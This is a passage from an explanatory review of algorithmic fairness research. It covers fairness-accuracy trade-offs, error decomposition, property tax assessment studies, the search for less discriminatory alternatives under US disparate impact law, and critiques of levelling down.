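On three of the five census tasks in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the scores that gave the highest accuracy after unprocessing came from a model trained with a fairness method. Some fair models were also more accurate on new data than ordinary gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train. Fairness appears to improve accuracy if a study compares such a model with a hastily trained baseline, and the loss of accuracy appears larger than it is if the study tunes the baseline carefully but leaves the fair model at its default settings.

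### Data splits, small groups and significance

The data used to set the thresholds can matter as much as the constraint. Narla set them on the same records used to train the model. A random forest can almost memorize its training records, so its scores for them are far more confident than its scores for new people. Thresholds that equalize the groups in the training data may therefore not equalize them for new people. In the data on student performance, the constraint widened the random forest's gap between groups from 24 to 36 points. When Narla set the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap fell to less than 1 point. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on a separate cohort.

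Very small groups cause a different kind of error. Narla's COMPAS test set contains seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the usual fairness measures take the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, however small. One or two decisions about those eight people can therefore determine the result. Before any constraint was applied, the gradient boosting model had an equalized odds gap of 100 points, the largest possible, but 30 without these two groups. When Narla left out all groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the constraint reduced the gap in selection rates for 13 of the 14 most unfair models instead of 9.

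Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a loss. Chen and colleagues found a significant fall in accuracy in two thirds of their combinations, while Rodolfa and colleagues found no significant fall in precision anywhere. These results could have differed even if the losses were the same size, because Chen and colleagues repeated each test 50 times and Rodolfa and colleagues had at most ten cohorts. Chen and colleagues also classified effects as large or small, but they measured size relative to the variation between runs. In Lin and Booth's results, the accuracy of the unconstrained COMPAS model varies by only 0.4 points between splits, so a loss of about a third of a point would count as a large effect.

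## Better data and model choice as a way to raise both

Most organizations use models that are worse than the best their data would allow, and they can often replace them with models that are both fairer and more accurate. This is consistent with the argument that a fairness constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained rule, because the models being replaced are seldom the best.

The two-density example shows the difference. Suppose a lender at first knows only each applicant's group. Its most accurate rule is to approve everyone in Group 1, where two thirds of people repay, and nobody in Group 2, where one third do. The lender then buys data that reveal each applicant's probability of repaying.

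| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, no constraint | 66.7% | 100 points |
| New data, no constraint | 75.0% | 50 points |
| New data, statistical parity | 69.5% | None |

With the new data, the lender can satisfy statistical parity and be 2.8 points more accurate than before. But the constraint still lowers accuracy, since the lender could have reached 75.0% without it.

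Once the lender has the new data, giving up 5.5 points of accuracy for parity is a move along the fairness-accuracy frontier. Buying the data raised the frontier, because the frontier depends on what the designer knows. An organization can also move towards its existing frontier by training a better model on the data it has. Better data and better training can improve fairness and accuracy together, though neither is certain to. Researchers who report a trade-off have mostly measured movement along the frontier, while many who report none have measured movement towards it.

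### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argued that designers should find out why a model makes more errors about one group before they constrain the model. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' error rates and split each group's errors into three parts. In an invented example, a model is wrong about 13% of men and 23% of women.

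| Part of the error | Men | Women | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: errors that even the best possible model would make with the available attributes | 9% | 11% | Measure more attributes |
| Bias: extra errors because this type of model cannot fit the group well | 2% | 5% | Use a more flexible type of model |
| Variance: extra errors because the model depends on who happened to be in the training data | 2% | 7% | Collect more training examples, especially from this group |

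The gap is 10 points, of which 2 come from noise, 3 from bias and 5 from variance. Collecting more data about women is therefore the first thing to try. (With yes-or-no predictions the sum needs some corrections, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where the typical model would be wrong.)

If the designer eliminated all the bias and variance, the 2-point gap from noise would remain. Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved that no model can close such a gap unless the designer measures something new or adds bias or variance. In the example, adding bias or variance means making the model worse for men. They thought this worth considering only if the model is already close to the best possible one and no other useful attributes can be measured.

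The parts can also offset one another. If noise contributed more to the model's error for women than for men, but variance contributed less, collecting more data on everyone could widen the gap while making the model more accurate for both.

One of their experiments used the 1994 census income data. A random forest that could not see people's sex missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women. They retrained the model on samples of different sizes, averaged the results over 50 trials, and fitted curves of the form

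error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already 7.8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly change it.

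To find where new attributes might help, the researchers looked for groups in which the model's errors differed most between men and women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs the rates were closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. The researchers suggested dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, but did not have the data to test this.

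Liu and colleagues had found that adding census data did not shrink the gap in error rates between racial groups. The two findings are compatible, because a gap can shrink only to the minimum that their theorem describes, and the curves here also level off above zero.

### The limit set by the data

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished discrimination that comes from the data ("aleatoric") from discrimination that comes from the designer's choices ("epistemic"). To separate the two, they estimated the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on a given dataset under a fairness constraint, then measured how far existing methods fell short of it.

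Kim and colleagues had already searched over groups' confusion tables for the most accurate one that meets a fairness constraint, but no classifier could produce some of those tables from the available attributes. If the attributes reveal nothing about the outcome, for example, a classifier must select people with and without it at the same rate. Wang and colleagues excluded the impossible tables using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. Their program finds the most accurate table that meets the constraint and checks whether a classifier could produce it. If not, it adds a condition that rules the table out and searches again. Without these conditions, the estimated limit would have been useless, because it was close to 100% accuracy however strict the constraint.

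The program gives an upper bound on accuracy, and the results of real fairness methods give a lower bound. On the census and COMPAS data, two leading methods came close to the upper bound, so a better method would gain little accuracy on these datasets. But these were ideal conditions, because the researchers treated each dataset as the whole population and tested models on the same people they had trained them on. With limited data and new people, the methods would probably fall further short of the upper bound.

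In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the attribute values for men in the census data and 10%, 50% or 70% of those for women. They filled each blank with the attribute's most common value. As they deleted more of the women's data, both the limit and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell. The same happened when they deleted more data about black defendants than white ones from the COMPAS records. No model trained on the damaged records could have reached the old limit, but an organization with real gaps in its records could collect some of the missing data.

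### Property tax assessments

The largest test of whether better data improves both fairness and accuracy comes from American property taxes. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion. Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend towards the local average, overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. This makes the tax regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

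Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million sales of single-family homes in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties from 2018 to 2023. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price, and fairness by how regressive the assessments were. One of their fairness measures is the price-related differential,

PRD = (average of assessed value/price) ÷ (average assessed value/average price).

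Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The ratios of assessed value to price are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. Together, the homes are valued at 95% of their combined price. The price-related differential (PRD) is therefore 1.05/0.95, or about 1.11, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. To test whether more information would improve both accuracy and fairness, the researchers trained two linear models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three facts about a home, such as its floor area and year of construction. The other added 1 to 12 more, depending on what the county recorded. Both models also used the date of sale and were tested on the most recent year of sales.

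| | More facts about the home | Census data about the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant changes in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 44% of the counties tested, and in more than 99% of those counties they improved together. In the rest, at least one change was too small to distinguish from chance, so the study does not rule out small trade-offs there.

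The three-fact model was deliberately weak, so it was easy to improve. The second experiment started with counties' actual assessments, adjusted for the date of sale, and added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. Both measures improved significantly in about 14% of the counties tested. On average, assessed values fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were black.

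### Why accuracy and fairness rose together

Smith and colleagues also worked out when the two must move together, using a different measure of regressivity. It is the slope of a line that relates log(assessed value/price) to log(price). A slope of zero means a proportional tax, and a negative slope a regressive one. If a county replaces one model with another,

change in slope = [change in variance of predictions + change in (average error)² − change in mean squared error] ÷ [2 × variance of log prices].

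All the quantities on the right use logarithms of values and prices. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would wrongly imply that raising every assessment by the same percentage can change the slope.)

If the average error stays the same and the mean squared error falls, the tax becomes less regressive unless the predictions also become less spread out. It becomes more regressive, creating a trade-off with accuracy, only if the variance of the predictions falls by more than the mean squared error does.

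The connection is even closer for a model that fits well. The errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the slope is R² − 1, where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. With an R² of 60%, the slope is −0.4, and a home worth 10% more than another gets an assessment only about 6% higher. Any increase in R² moves the slope toward zero by the same amount, which makes the tax less regressive. The main results use other measures and new sales, so the match there need not be exact, but this relationship helps explain why trade-offs were so rare.

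Accuracy and fairness can conflict when a county corrects only some of its assessment errors. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Successful appeals correct the overvaluation of expensive homes but leave cheap ones overvalued, so assessments can become more accurate and more regressive.

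The property tax study provides little evidence about how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy, because its researchers did not impose any. They compared models with different information, whereas the 2017 theorem compares rules with the same information. Their models also predict a price instead of making a yes-or-no decision. And their fairness standard is unusually compatible with accuracy, since an assessor who predicted every price perfectly would produce a perfectly proportional tax. By contrast, a lender who predicted every default perfectly would still violate statistical parity if default rates differed between groups.

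Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs could become more common as assessors approach the frontier. Most assessors are probably still far from it. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical models to value homes, and the most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well.

### Models that are equally accurate but not equally fair

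Even without new data, a designer usually has more than one good model to choose from. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that many models can be equally accurate on the same task but differ in their predictions about individuals and in their effects on groups. Suppose two equally accurate models each wrongly reject 20 creditworthy applicants. One rejects 15 women and 5 men, and the other rejects 10 of each. A lender that picks the second model reduces the disparity without losing accuracy.

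Multiplicity also makes individual decisions harder to justify. If an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant, the lender cannot say that accuracy required the rejection.

If the lender already had the best possible model, there would generally be no equally accurate alternative with a smaller disparity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this precise by defining a less discriminatory alternative as a model that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair as the current one, and better in at least one of these respects. Such an alternative exists if and only if the current model is not on the accuracy-fairness frontier. Because regulators have limited data, the paper also provides a statistical test of whether one exists.

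### Why the size of the trade-off matters in law

"Less discriminatory alternative" is a term from American disparate impact law, in which courts use a three-step test to judge policies that apply the same rule to everyone but harm one group more than another.

1. The plaintiff shows that a policy harms a protected group more than others, for example that a lender approves fewer women than men.
2. The lender can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
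3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would meet that need with a smaller disparity.

The third step makes the fairness-accuracy trade-off a legal question. If a less discriminatory model is equally accurate, the lender does not need the disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search for such a model, instead of waiting for a plaintiff to find one.

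If every alternative is somewhat less accurate, whether a firm must adopt one depends on how much accuracy the law expects it to give up. American agencies have set different standards, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The housing department rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective". The Federal Housing Finance Agency suggested that comparable effectiveness is enough and that firms may have to bear minimal costs. Credit regulators have sometimes asked for "equally effective" alternatives and sometimes for "approximately equally effective" ones.

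The difference between these standards is important because the first reductions in a gap are the cheapest. In the two-density example, a lender that must accept a loss of one point of accuracy can reduce the gap in approval rates from 50 points to 29. If the law requires no loss at all, the gap stays at 50. (These figures assume a separate threshold for each group, which lending law would probably forbid.)

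The federal government has since turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither step repealed the employment statute, to which Congress added the doctrine in 1991, or overturned the 2015 Supreme Court decision that allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The doctrine has a weaker basis in other kinds of lending because no equivalent Supreme Court decision covers the credit statute, as Gillis, Meursault and Ustun noted in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024).

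Many lenders do search for alternatives. For *The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026, the nonprofit Upturn and its coauthors interviewed 35 people who work in fair lending. Some described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Such lenders are willing to give up a little performance for fairness, as well as to look for models that improve both. Other lenders searched much less thoroughly.

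### Searching for an alternative

Gillis and colleagues turned the search into an optimization problem:

find the model with the smallest disparity, provided that its false negative rate and its false positive rate are no higher than the current model's.

They limited both error rates because equal accuracy does not guarantee equal profit. If a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, it should approve only people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. Replacing a wrongful rejection with a default would leave accuracy unchanged but cost the lender money.

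Their program searches all linear classifiers, which add up an applicant's attributes with fixed weights and approve anyone whose total is high enough. Given enough time, it either finds the one with the smallest disparity or proves that none satisfies the limits. They ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of current model and three market conditions. One audit used credit data from the scoring company FICO to compare applicants with long and short credit histories.

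| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| False negative rate | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| False positive rate | 9.6% | 8.6% |

They found models with smaller disparities in all 18 audits, and the improvement held up on new data in 15. But for one type of model on the German credit data, the alternatives had slightly more false positives than the current model, so they did not strictly qualify. Some of the other gains were tiny because the disparity was already below one percentage point.

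The audits also favoured the alternatives, because the researchers fitted them to the same data used for the comparison, while the current models had been trained on data from other people. The German audits used only about 200 people with 56 attributes each. In most of these audits, the alternative approved every creditworthy applicant, while the current model rejected between 16% and 52% of those applicants. This suggests that the alternatives had partly memorized the data, so the check on new data is essential.

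### What a search cannot establish

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, proved that results on existing data are never enough to identify a genuine less discriminatory alternative. If no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. For example, a rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every new applicant. No lender could use this rule, but it would pass a test that measured accuracy on the old applicants and disparity on the new ones. A court must therefore judge whether a proposed model would also work for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues argue that this requires a standard of reasonableness, and that complex models deserve more suspicion than simple ones.

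They also calculated when a model is too good to have an equally useful alternative with no disparity. They measured usefulness by

U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate,

where λ is the relative cost of false positives. If Group 1 has the higher base rate, such an alternative exists if and only if the current model's U is at most

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates. In the two-density example with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 1/3, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83.3%. The unconstrained model is 75% accurate, so by this test the lender could eliminate the disparity without losing accuracy.

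But it could do so only if it knew in advance who would repay. The theorem covers every possible set of decisions, including those that no model could make from the available attributes. With the attributes in the example, the best model that satisfies statistical parity is 69.5% accurate. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives in their theorem may not be available in practice. The result shows that different base rates alone don't prove a firm's disparity is unavoidable, but it does not show that the firm could have done better.

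Their third result is that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, even with full knowledge of the population, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a firm with this knowledge can quickly find a model almost as good as the best one. If the law requires an alternative to be significantly better than the current model, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak excuse.

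They then tested a simple search that a firm could run. It trains 100 similar models by resampling the training data, picks the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second dataset, and tests that model on a third. The table compares, on census data, the chosen model with the average of the 100.

| Type of model | Change in gap (points) | Change in U (points) | How often the chosen model was really the fairest |
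|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

Only the random forest clearly improved on both counts, and its gap narrowed by just one point. On the much smaller German credit dataset, no reduction was significant, and the chosen model was actually the fairest about 1% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues concluded that punishing firms for considering and rejecting such a model may be a mistake.

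### What withholding group membership costs

American lenders may not base decisions on characteristics such as race or sex. The law encourages them to reduce disparities, and they can compare models by their effects on each group. But using separate thresholds for men and women, the most accurate way to reduce disparities, would probably be illegal. Public bodies that set separate thresholds by race face a similar problem under the Constitution.

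The cost can be very large. In the two-density example, suppose the designer knows each person's risk but not their group. The unconstrained rule is unaffected, because it applies the same threshold to everyone anyway. But for any rule that depends only on risk,

accuracy = 50% + half the gap in selection rates.

| | No constraint | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|
| Designer can use group membership | 75.0% | 69.5% |
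| Designer sees only risk | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Without using group membership, the only way to achieve parity here is to give up all the benefit of prediction. This case is extreme because the designer knows only risk. If other attributes partly reveal a person's group, a model can use them instead, as the hiring model of Lipton and colleagues did with hair length.

Lipton and colleagues also tested this on real applications to an American master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then compared group-specific thresholds with an existing method that uses sex in training but not in decisions. The existing method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% at the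 same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. The existing method also rejected five women whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, because their other attributes resembled those of male applicants.

They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The thresholds in the last column give the same accuracy as the method in the previous column.

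| Prediction | No constraint | Group used only in training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Thresholds came much closer to parity in four of the five cases. Withholding group membership accounts for only part of the difference, because the competing method approximates the best model of its kind rather than finding it. On the credit card data, that method lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the disparity. A better method could have avoided this without access to people's sex.

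Using group membership badly can also increase errors. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained a separate model for each group, errors increased in both groups because each model had data from fewer people.

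## The dispute over who bears the cost and what to measure

Accuracy is measured over everybody, so a loss of accuracy does not show who suffers from the extra mistakes. Two mistakes that count equally towards accuracy can also do different amounts of harm. Researchers who agree on the mathematics therefore still disagree about whether a fairness constraint is worthwhile. Some critics worry less about the lost accuracy than about the people the constraint is meant to help, because they think it often makes those people worse off.

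### Harm to the people whom parity should protect

Corbett-Davies and Goel made this case in 2018 against criteria that equalize selection rates or error rates. They pointed out that the harms and benefits of a decision often stay within one community. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing a dangerous defendant mainly endangers people from the same community. A borrower benefits from a loan but also pays the penalties for a default. If the stakes are about equal for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each group, so moving a group's threshold in either direction hurts that group.

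Suppose that the outcome in the two-density example is repayment, and that a repaid loan helps the borrower exactly as much as a default hurts them. The table covers 1,200 applicants from each group.

| Group and rule | Approved | Repay | Default | Repaid loans minus defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, one threshold | 900 | 700 | 200 | 500 |
| Group 1, statistical parity | 600 | 517 | 83 | 434 |
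| Group 2, one threshold | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Group 2, statistical parity | 600 | 317 | 283 | 34 |

Statistical parity doubles the number of loans to Group 2 and wipes out two thirds of the benefit that the group gets from borrowing.

This conclusion depends on how much a default hurts. If it does only half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, parity raises Group 2's net benefit from 150 to 176. But then the lender's 50% threshold is too strict for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank's best threshold may differ from society's, but they argue that once policymakers have settled on the right balance, a single threshold is again the best rule. Here that threshold would be one third, which gives Group 2 a net benefit of 178 and, unlike parity, also helps Group 1.

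Requiring equal error rates can do similar harm. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 American adults. Among patients with diabetes, screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would miss 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. To miss 0.7% of both groups, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. The constraint would therefore reduce missed diagnoses in the majority but increase them at least sevenfold in a minority. White patients would be worse off overall only if 1.5% correctly balances the value of a diagnosis against the cost of a test.

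Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer to compare policies by their consequences. They simulated a city where 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents have upcoming court dates, and where missing one can lead to arrest and jail. The city has $10,000 for rides to court, at $5 a mile, and Black residents live farther away on average. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. The researchers think neither choice is uniquely correct. Policymakers have to decide whether the more even split is worth 20 more missed court dates, a tradeoff that a designer who simply imposed parity would not consider.

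### The case for equal error rates

Defenders of equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes. In the Broward County estimates, 32% of harmless black defendants are jailed under a single threshold, compared with 14% of harmless white defendants. The distribution of risk may explain the gap, but a harmless person is still jailed because others with a similar record are dangerous. One group of defenders, Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, sees "no obvious reason why some individuals should deserve or need" more prediction errors than others (quoted in Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*).

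The legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers a way to accept this without giving up accurate scores. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) summarizes her view that accuracy concerns what one ought to believe and fairness concerns what one ought to do. A court could then believe the best available risk score and still owe harmless people of every race the same protection from jail.

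Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds makes a lender pay for poor predictions and so gives it a reason to improve them. They did not test whether lenders respond this way. The argument is also weaker when an organization can pass the loss on to others. If a hospital equalizes the share of cancers it detects across groups by detecting fewer in one group, the harm falls on patients in that group.

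Corbett-Davies and Goel would correct unjust errors by improving the scores. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, while preventing just as much crime. But better scores do not remove the gap in false positive rates between groups whose true risks differ. The two sides disagree about whether that remaining gap is unjust in itself.

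### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues object mainly to how equality constraints work in practice. A constraint such as equal opportunity requires two groups' rates to match but does not specify at what level. Designers pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the chosen model usually raises the disadvantaged group's rate and lowers the other group's.

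Suppose a model that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. To catch more of these cases, a hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients until the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this practice, which they call levelling down. Their objection does not apply when a programme has few places, as in those Rodolfa and colleagues studied, because every place one group loses goes to someone in another.

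They propose replacing equality with a floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint. Every group must reach a certain selection rate or true positive rate, so lowering the rate of a group above the floor does not help meet the constraint. The effect in the two-density example depends on where the floor is set.

| Rule | Approved (Groups 1, 2) | Accuracy (Groups 1, 2) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
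| One threshold | 75%, 25% | 75.0%, 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Statistical parity | 50%, 50% | 69.5%, 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Approve at least 50% of each group | 75%, 50% | 75.0%, 69.5% | 72.3% |
| Approve at least 75% of each group | 75%, 75% | 75.0%, 55.1% | 65.0% |

With a floor of 50%, Group 2 has the same approval rate as under parity, Group 1 loses no approvals, and the lender is more accurate than under parity. But a gap of 25 points remains between the groups. Closing it without reducing Group 1's approvals requires a floor of 75%, which lowers accuracy by 10 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary parity does. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same ordering when they fitted such rules to census income data.

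They accept levelling down in some circumstances. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the legal question was settled, as a step towards marriage for everyone. Similarly, a developer could limit a model's accuracy for a company's main customers until the company fixes it for the rest. But they argue that fairness researchers rarely offer such a justification and mostly level down without noticing. Published results often report only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell whether it closed because one group gained or the other lost.

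### Image classifiers that got worse for both groups

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version in neural networks that classify photographs. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing eyeglasses, and compared people labelled male with everyone else. One method they tested adds a penalty, based on one from Wick and colleagues, when the two groups' average scores differ among people who have the attribute. The figures are averages over 13 attributes.

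| Model | Gap in true positive rates (points) | True positive rates (lower, higher group) | Accuracy in the worse group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per attribute | 12.5 | 61.3%, 73.9% | 90.1% |
| With the penalty | 3.8 | 52.3%, 56.1% | 87.9% |
| With computer-generated training images | 14.3 | 59.8%, 74.1% | 90.4% |
| One network for all attributes | 15.2 | 57.1%, 72.3% | 89.5% |
| With separate outputs for each group | 9.6 | 66.1%, 75.6% | 88.9% |

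The penalty removed most of the gap, but the network then missed more people in both groups. Zietlow and colleagues explain that a large network classifies its training photographs almost perfectly for everyone, so a constraint on the training data has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, where it comes from what Chen, Johansson and Sontag called variance. A penalty may narrow the gap just by adding noise to training, since a model that guesses at random treats both groups alike.

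Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its accuracy in the worst-off group and collecting more data from that group. Their method, which generates extra training images, was the only one to pass this test, but it raised that accuracy by just 0.2 points and widened the gap in true positive rates. The last model in the table fails the test, although it found more true cases in both groups and might well be the best of the five for a disease that is dangerous to miss.

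### Constraints that lower every group's welfare

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that stricter constraints can also hurt every group when the classifier is simple. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a favorable decision, such as a loan. Their classifier, a support vector machine, draws a straight boundary between approved and rejected applicants. The constraint caps the covariance between group membership and an applicant's position relative to the boundary at ε.

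1. As the designer lowers ε, the boundary moves and the classifier fits the data less well, but at first nobody's decision changes. The classifier counts as fairer although no applicant is better off.
2. At certain values of ε, an applicant crosses the boundary. If that person loses a loan, one group is worse off, the other gains nothing, and the lender has a worse classifier.
3. Several such steps can leave both groups with fewer loans.

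Someone who always prefers the fairer classifier will sometimes choose one that leaves the lender and both groups worse off. Hu and Chen found such cases in census income data.

The result partly reflects the choice of constraint, because covariance only approximates the gap in approval rates. It could not happen with the best group-specific thresholds for statistical parity, because tightening that constraint lowers one group's threshold whenever it raises the other's, so one group always gains approvals. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes equalizing the groups' welfare directly, but a designer could still satisfy such a constraint by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

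### The same constraints under different measures

Hu and Chen's measure counts every loan as a benefit, even one that ends in default. The table compares it with other measures in the two-density example.

| Measure | One threshold | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy in the worse-off group | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| True positive rate in the worse-off group | 50% | 65% | 73% |
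| Approval rate in the worse-off group | 25% | 50% | 43% |
| Group 2's repaid loans minus defaults, per 1,200 applicants | 100 | 34 | 64 |

Both constraints worsen results on the first, second and last measures and improve them on the other two. Approval rates and true positive rates have a weakness, though, because a lender could maximize both by approving everyone.

When the risk scores are correct, measuring the worst-off group's accuracy instead of overall accuracy makes little difference. A threshold of 50% already minimizes the errors in each group, so any constraint that changes decisions in the worst-off group must increase its errors. The choice of measure matters more when the model predicts badly for one group because it has too little data or is too simple to fit both groups. A designer who aims to reduce the worst-off group's errors will then choose a different model and accept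 lower overall accuracy.

### Assumptions behind the trade-off

Cooper and Abrams think the problem starts when researchers treat fairness and accuracy as competing goals, and they identify four assumptions in the literature. The argument that a constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained model depends very little on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Does the mathematics need it? |
|---|---|
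| Fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed | No. The best constrained model can be just as accurate |
| Equality between groups captures fairness | No. The argument covers any constraint, including a floor or a preference for one group |
| Researchers can measure both values without regard to history | Only to interpret the result. A loss measured on biased records may not be a real loss |
| Collecting more data about marginalized people is a reasonable remedy | No |

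Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that only fairness needs a justification. One could equally speak of the cost of accuracy. In the two-density example, gaining the last 1.5 points of accuracy widens the gap in approval rates by 25 points. Gillis and colleagues likewise treated disparity as the quantity to minimize.

Critics also fault researchers who deny that the trade-off is inherent. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, criticizes Dutta and colleagues for suggesting that organizations collect more information about only the disadvantaged group. Such groups are often under heavier surveillance already, and the remedy would add to it. Cooper and Abrams add that it is contradictory to blame a trade-off on past discrimination and then assume that the recorded labels are correct. They exempt Wick and colleagues, who had pointed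 out this inconsistency themselves.

Whether the complaint about surveillance applies depends on the kind of data. An applicant may have good reason not to tell a lender about their gender identity, but Smith and colleagues improved property tax assessments with facts about houses and published neighbourhood statistics. Cooper and Abrams also wrote that they knew of no work that explicitly modelled past unfairness to correct for it. Calders and Verwer had tried this in 2010 with a hidden variable for the unbiased label, and Blum and Stangl's 2019 theorem is about such a model.

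### How people judge unequal accuracy

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people whether differences between groups can make unequal results fair. Participants read about a hospital that uses AI to predict cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate, and there is three times as much data for Race A as for Race B. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7.

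| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

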